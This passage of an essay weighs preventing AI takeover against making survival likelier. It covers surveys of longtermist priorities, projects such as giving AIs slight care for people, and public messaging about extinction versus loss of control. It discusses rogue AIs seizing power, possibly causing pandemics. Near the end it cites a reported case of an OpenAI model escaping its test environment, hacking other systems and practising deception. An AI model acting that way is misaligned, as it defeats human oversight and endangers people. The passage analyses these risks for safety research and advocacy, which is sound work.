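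The third part is the value of improving what happens if prevention fails. Suppose the chance of takeover is 10%, human control is worth 100 and the average future after a takeover is worth 37.5, as in the first worked example. Work that raises the 37.5 to 40 adds 0.10 × 2.5, or 0.25, to the expected value. Cutting the chance of takeover by 0.4 percentage points would add the same amount. Someone who follows Maxipok would work on cutting the chance of takeover without considering the alternative.

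MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with a broader focus on "grand challenges", events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. AI takeover easily qualifies on most estimates. Even a 1% chance of a takeover that makes the future 10% worse than it would be under human control reaches the threshold. Their argument therefore gives longtermists a reason to take up other causes alongside AI safety, such as the rights of digital minds and the allocation of resources in space, but it doesn't show that AI safety matters less than they thought.

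### What people in the field favor

Hutchinson thinks longtermists have shifted their focus from AI takeover towards extreme concentration of human power for three main reasons. Today's AI systems understand what people want better than many researchers expected, so alignment looks more promising. AI has improved at a medium pace, which gives ambitious people time to plan how to control it but may not give governments time to respond. And she thinks the US government is in a worse state than people might have expected. She thinks these reasons justify some change but is unsure how much. Her three reasons don't include people surviving a takeover, but in his reply MacAskill gave survival and the AI's own expansion into space as a large part of his explanation.

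MacAskill also reported a poll he ran in February 2026 at a summit on existential security. The 16 respondents ranked nine causes for a highly capable person who could work on any of them. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. AI's effect on society's reasoning and decision-making tied for third with governance after human-level AI, and biological risks came fifth. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative.

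A larger survey, taken before the same summit, asked attendees whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each area. Of the 59 who agreed to share their answers, 73% wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover. That area averaged +0.78 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), compared with −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI.

Respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, so the −0.14 does not mean that they think AI takeover is a minor problem. The question was about extra resources, and they may have marked misaligned AI down because it already gets the most. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned strongly towards less. One critic objected that the organizers had invited people who mostly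 shared a set of views, and that prominent attendees had circulated memos in favor of work on human takeover.

The survey did not ask whether people would survive an AI takeover, so it cannot show whether beliefs about survival affect anyone's priorities. But a human dictator would usually want living subjects, so the concern about human takeover suggests that people who put this danger first think losing control of the future can be terrible even if nobody dies.

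In March 2025, an online forum for effective altruists held *Existential Choices Debate Week*, which shows how easily the meaning of survival can confuse these discussions. Members voted on whether an extra person or dollar does more good by making "our" extinction less likely or by improving the futures in which "we" survive. A footnote defined "our" and "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life. An AI that killed every human and settled the stars would therefore not have caused "our" extinction, and MacAskill pointed out that most AI safety work would count as improving futures where "we" survive. In the *Discussion Thread*, one voter said they ignored the footnote because it changed the meaning so much.

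In the symposium, MacAskill put the chance of permanently losing Earth-originating intelligent life this century at 1–5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on AI, put it at about 90% without a moratorium. Their estimates differ so much partly because Colbourn thinks AI successors probably wouldn't matter morally, so he counts a world with only AIs as extinct.

Voters who favored preventing extinction often said that they did not know how to improve the far future, or that more moral views support survival. Some voters on the other side thought that future lives might contain too much suffering, and others thought that extinction already gets more attention. One member thought the whole debate was a mistake because few projects fall neatly on one side and publicly debating whether extinction is the top priority could alienate people who would otherwise help. The first objection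 is fair for most AI safety work, which reduces deaths and loss of control together, but some projects are worth doing only if people could survive a misaligned AI.

### Work that matters only if people could survive

Preparing for an AI takeover could reduce the number of people it kills. Greenblatt notes that rogue AIs might cause pandemics in failed attempts to gain power, and that some measures could reduce deaths from these pandemics without stopping a later takeover. Shulman and Thornley recommend better protective equipment and prototype vaccines against the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, which would help whether the attacker was a person or an AI.

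They also suggest refuges that would help civilization recover from a catastrophe. These are less useful against a takeover, because an AI would still be in charge when people left the refuge.

Another approach is to make AI systems care slightly about people, in case they take over anyway. Greenblatt thinks such a small motivation would do little to prevent deaths in the takeover itself or to stop an AI that actively wants to kill people, but it could protect people from the AI's industrial expansion. On his estimates, raising the chance of this motivation from 85% to 95% would raise the chance of this protection from 68% to 76%.

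The table compares these projects with ordinary prevention, assuming a 10% chance of takeover and the middle survival odds. The third row also assumes that a quarter of people die in the takeover itself. That row is an upper estimate because some AIs would spare people for other reasons.

| Project | Expected lives saved among people alive now | Gain on the total view, in people alive at one time |
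|---|---|---|
| Cut the chance of takeover from 10% to 9% | 41 million | 10²¹ |
| Cut the share of people killed from 51% to 46% | 40 million | under 10⁸ |
| Raise the chance that an AI cares slightly from 85% to 95% | up to 48 million | under 10⁸ |

On a person-affecting view, all three are about equally valuable, so the best choice is whichever is easiest. On the total view, prevention is more than ten trillion times as valuable as the other two, unless an AI that cares about people would also make better use of the stars. Someone with a person-affecting view should also stick to prevention if they think a misaligned AI that took over would kill nearly everyone whatever we did.

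It may be very hard to give an AI a slight concern for people. One of Greenblatt's readers argued that an AI would have to care about actual humans, in a way that still served them once it was superintelligent. Developers who could achieve that could probably prevent the takeover. If they fell short, the reader expected something like simulated people who say "amazing work" all day. This objection is strong if care and obedience fail together, but weaker if training can instill one without the other, as Davidson suspects. A distorted concern for people might also be worse than none, so it seems safer to aim for an AI that leaves people alone than for one with its own idea of what is good for them.

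### What to tell the public

Someone who thinks a takeover has a 25% chance of killing everyone can honestly warn of extinction risk but cannot honestly predict that everyone will die. Yudkowsky and Soares can, because they believe it. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that they often use a more careful version of the title, limited to AI built with techniques like today's. That qualification is about how the AI is built and does not address what a takeover would do to people.

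In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one commenter worried that the message might also lead people to give up or to accept a dangerous centralization of AI development. The commenter was unsure whether the message did more harm than good, but thought the risk of defeatism did not justify misleading people about one's views.

Talk of extinction may also fail to persuade people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly saw four at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers think reminders of death make people defensive, and that few can connect an AI takeover with their own lives. But they did not test loss of control as a separate theme, and a warning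 about it might seem as remote as one about extinction.

Other polls find that many people accept both warnings.

| Poll | Finding |
|---|---|
| 2023, US public | 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed |
| May–June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 6% named AI as one of their top two issues |
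| June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should address it |

The first result comes from Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, which also found that opponents of the statement most often thought other problems were more important. The second comes from Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The third, from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), is weaker evidence for "loss of control" than it looks, because voters only had to agree or disagree with a single statement. When the institute made voters choose between federal oversight and a lighter approach, support for oversight was between 62% and 78%. Some people may also take "loss of control" to mean that companies or employers will have too much power over them.

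The main advantage of talking about "loss of control" rather than extinction is that people can see small examples of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that tested messages about AI risk. In July, warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August, the researchers replaced them with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and practiced deception. Participants found catastrophic risk much more plausible, and many were horrified. The groups were small and the researchers also changed other parts of the script, so the story may not explain the whole difference.

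In the July groups, people supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If that is true more widely, campaigners gain little by exaggerating the death toll. Exaggerating is also risky, because a critic who shows that an AI might keep some people alive will seem to have refuted the whole case for preventing a takeover.
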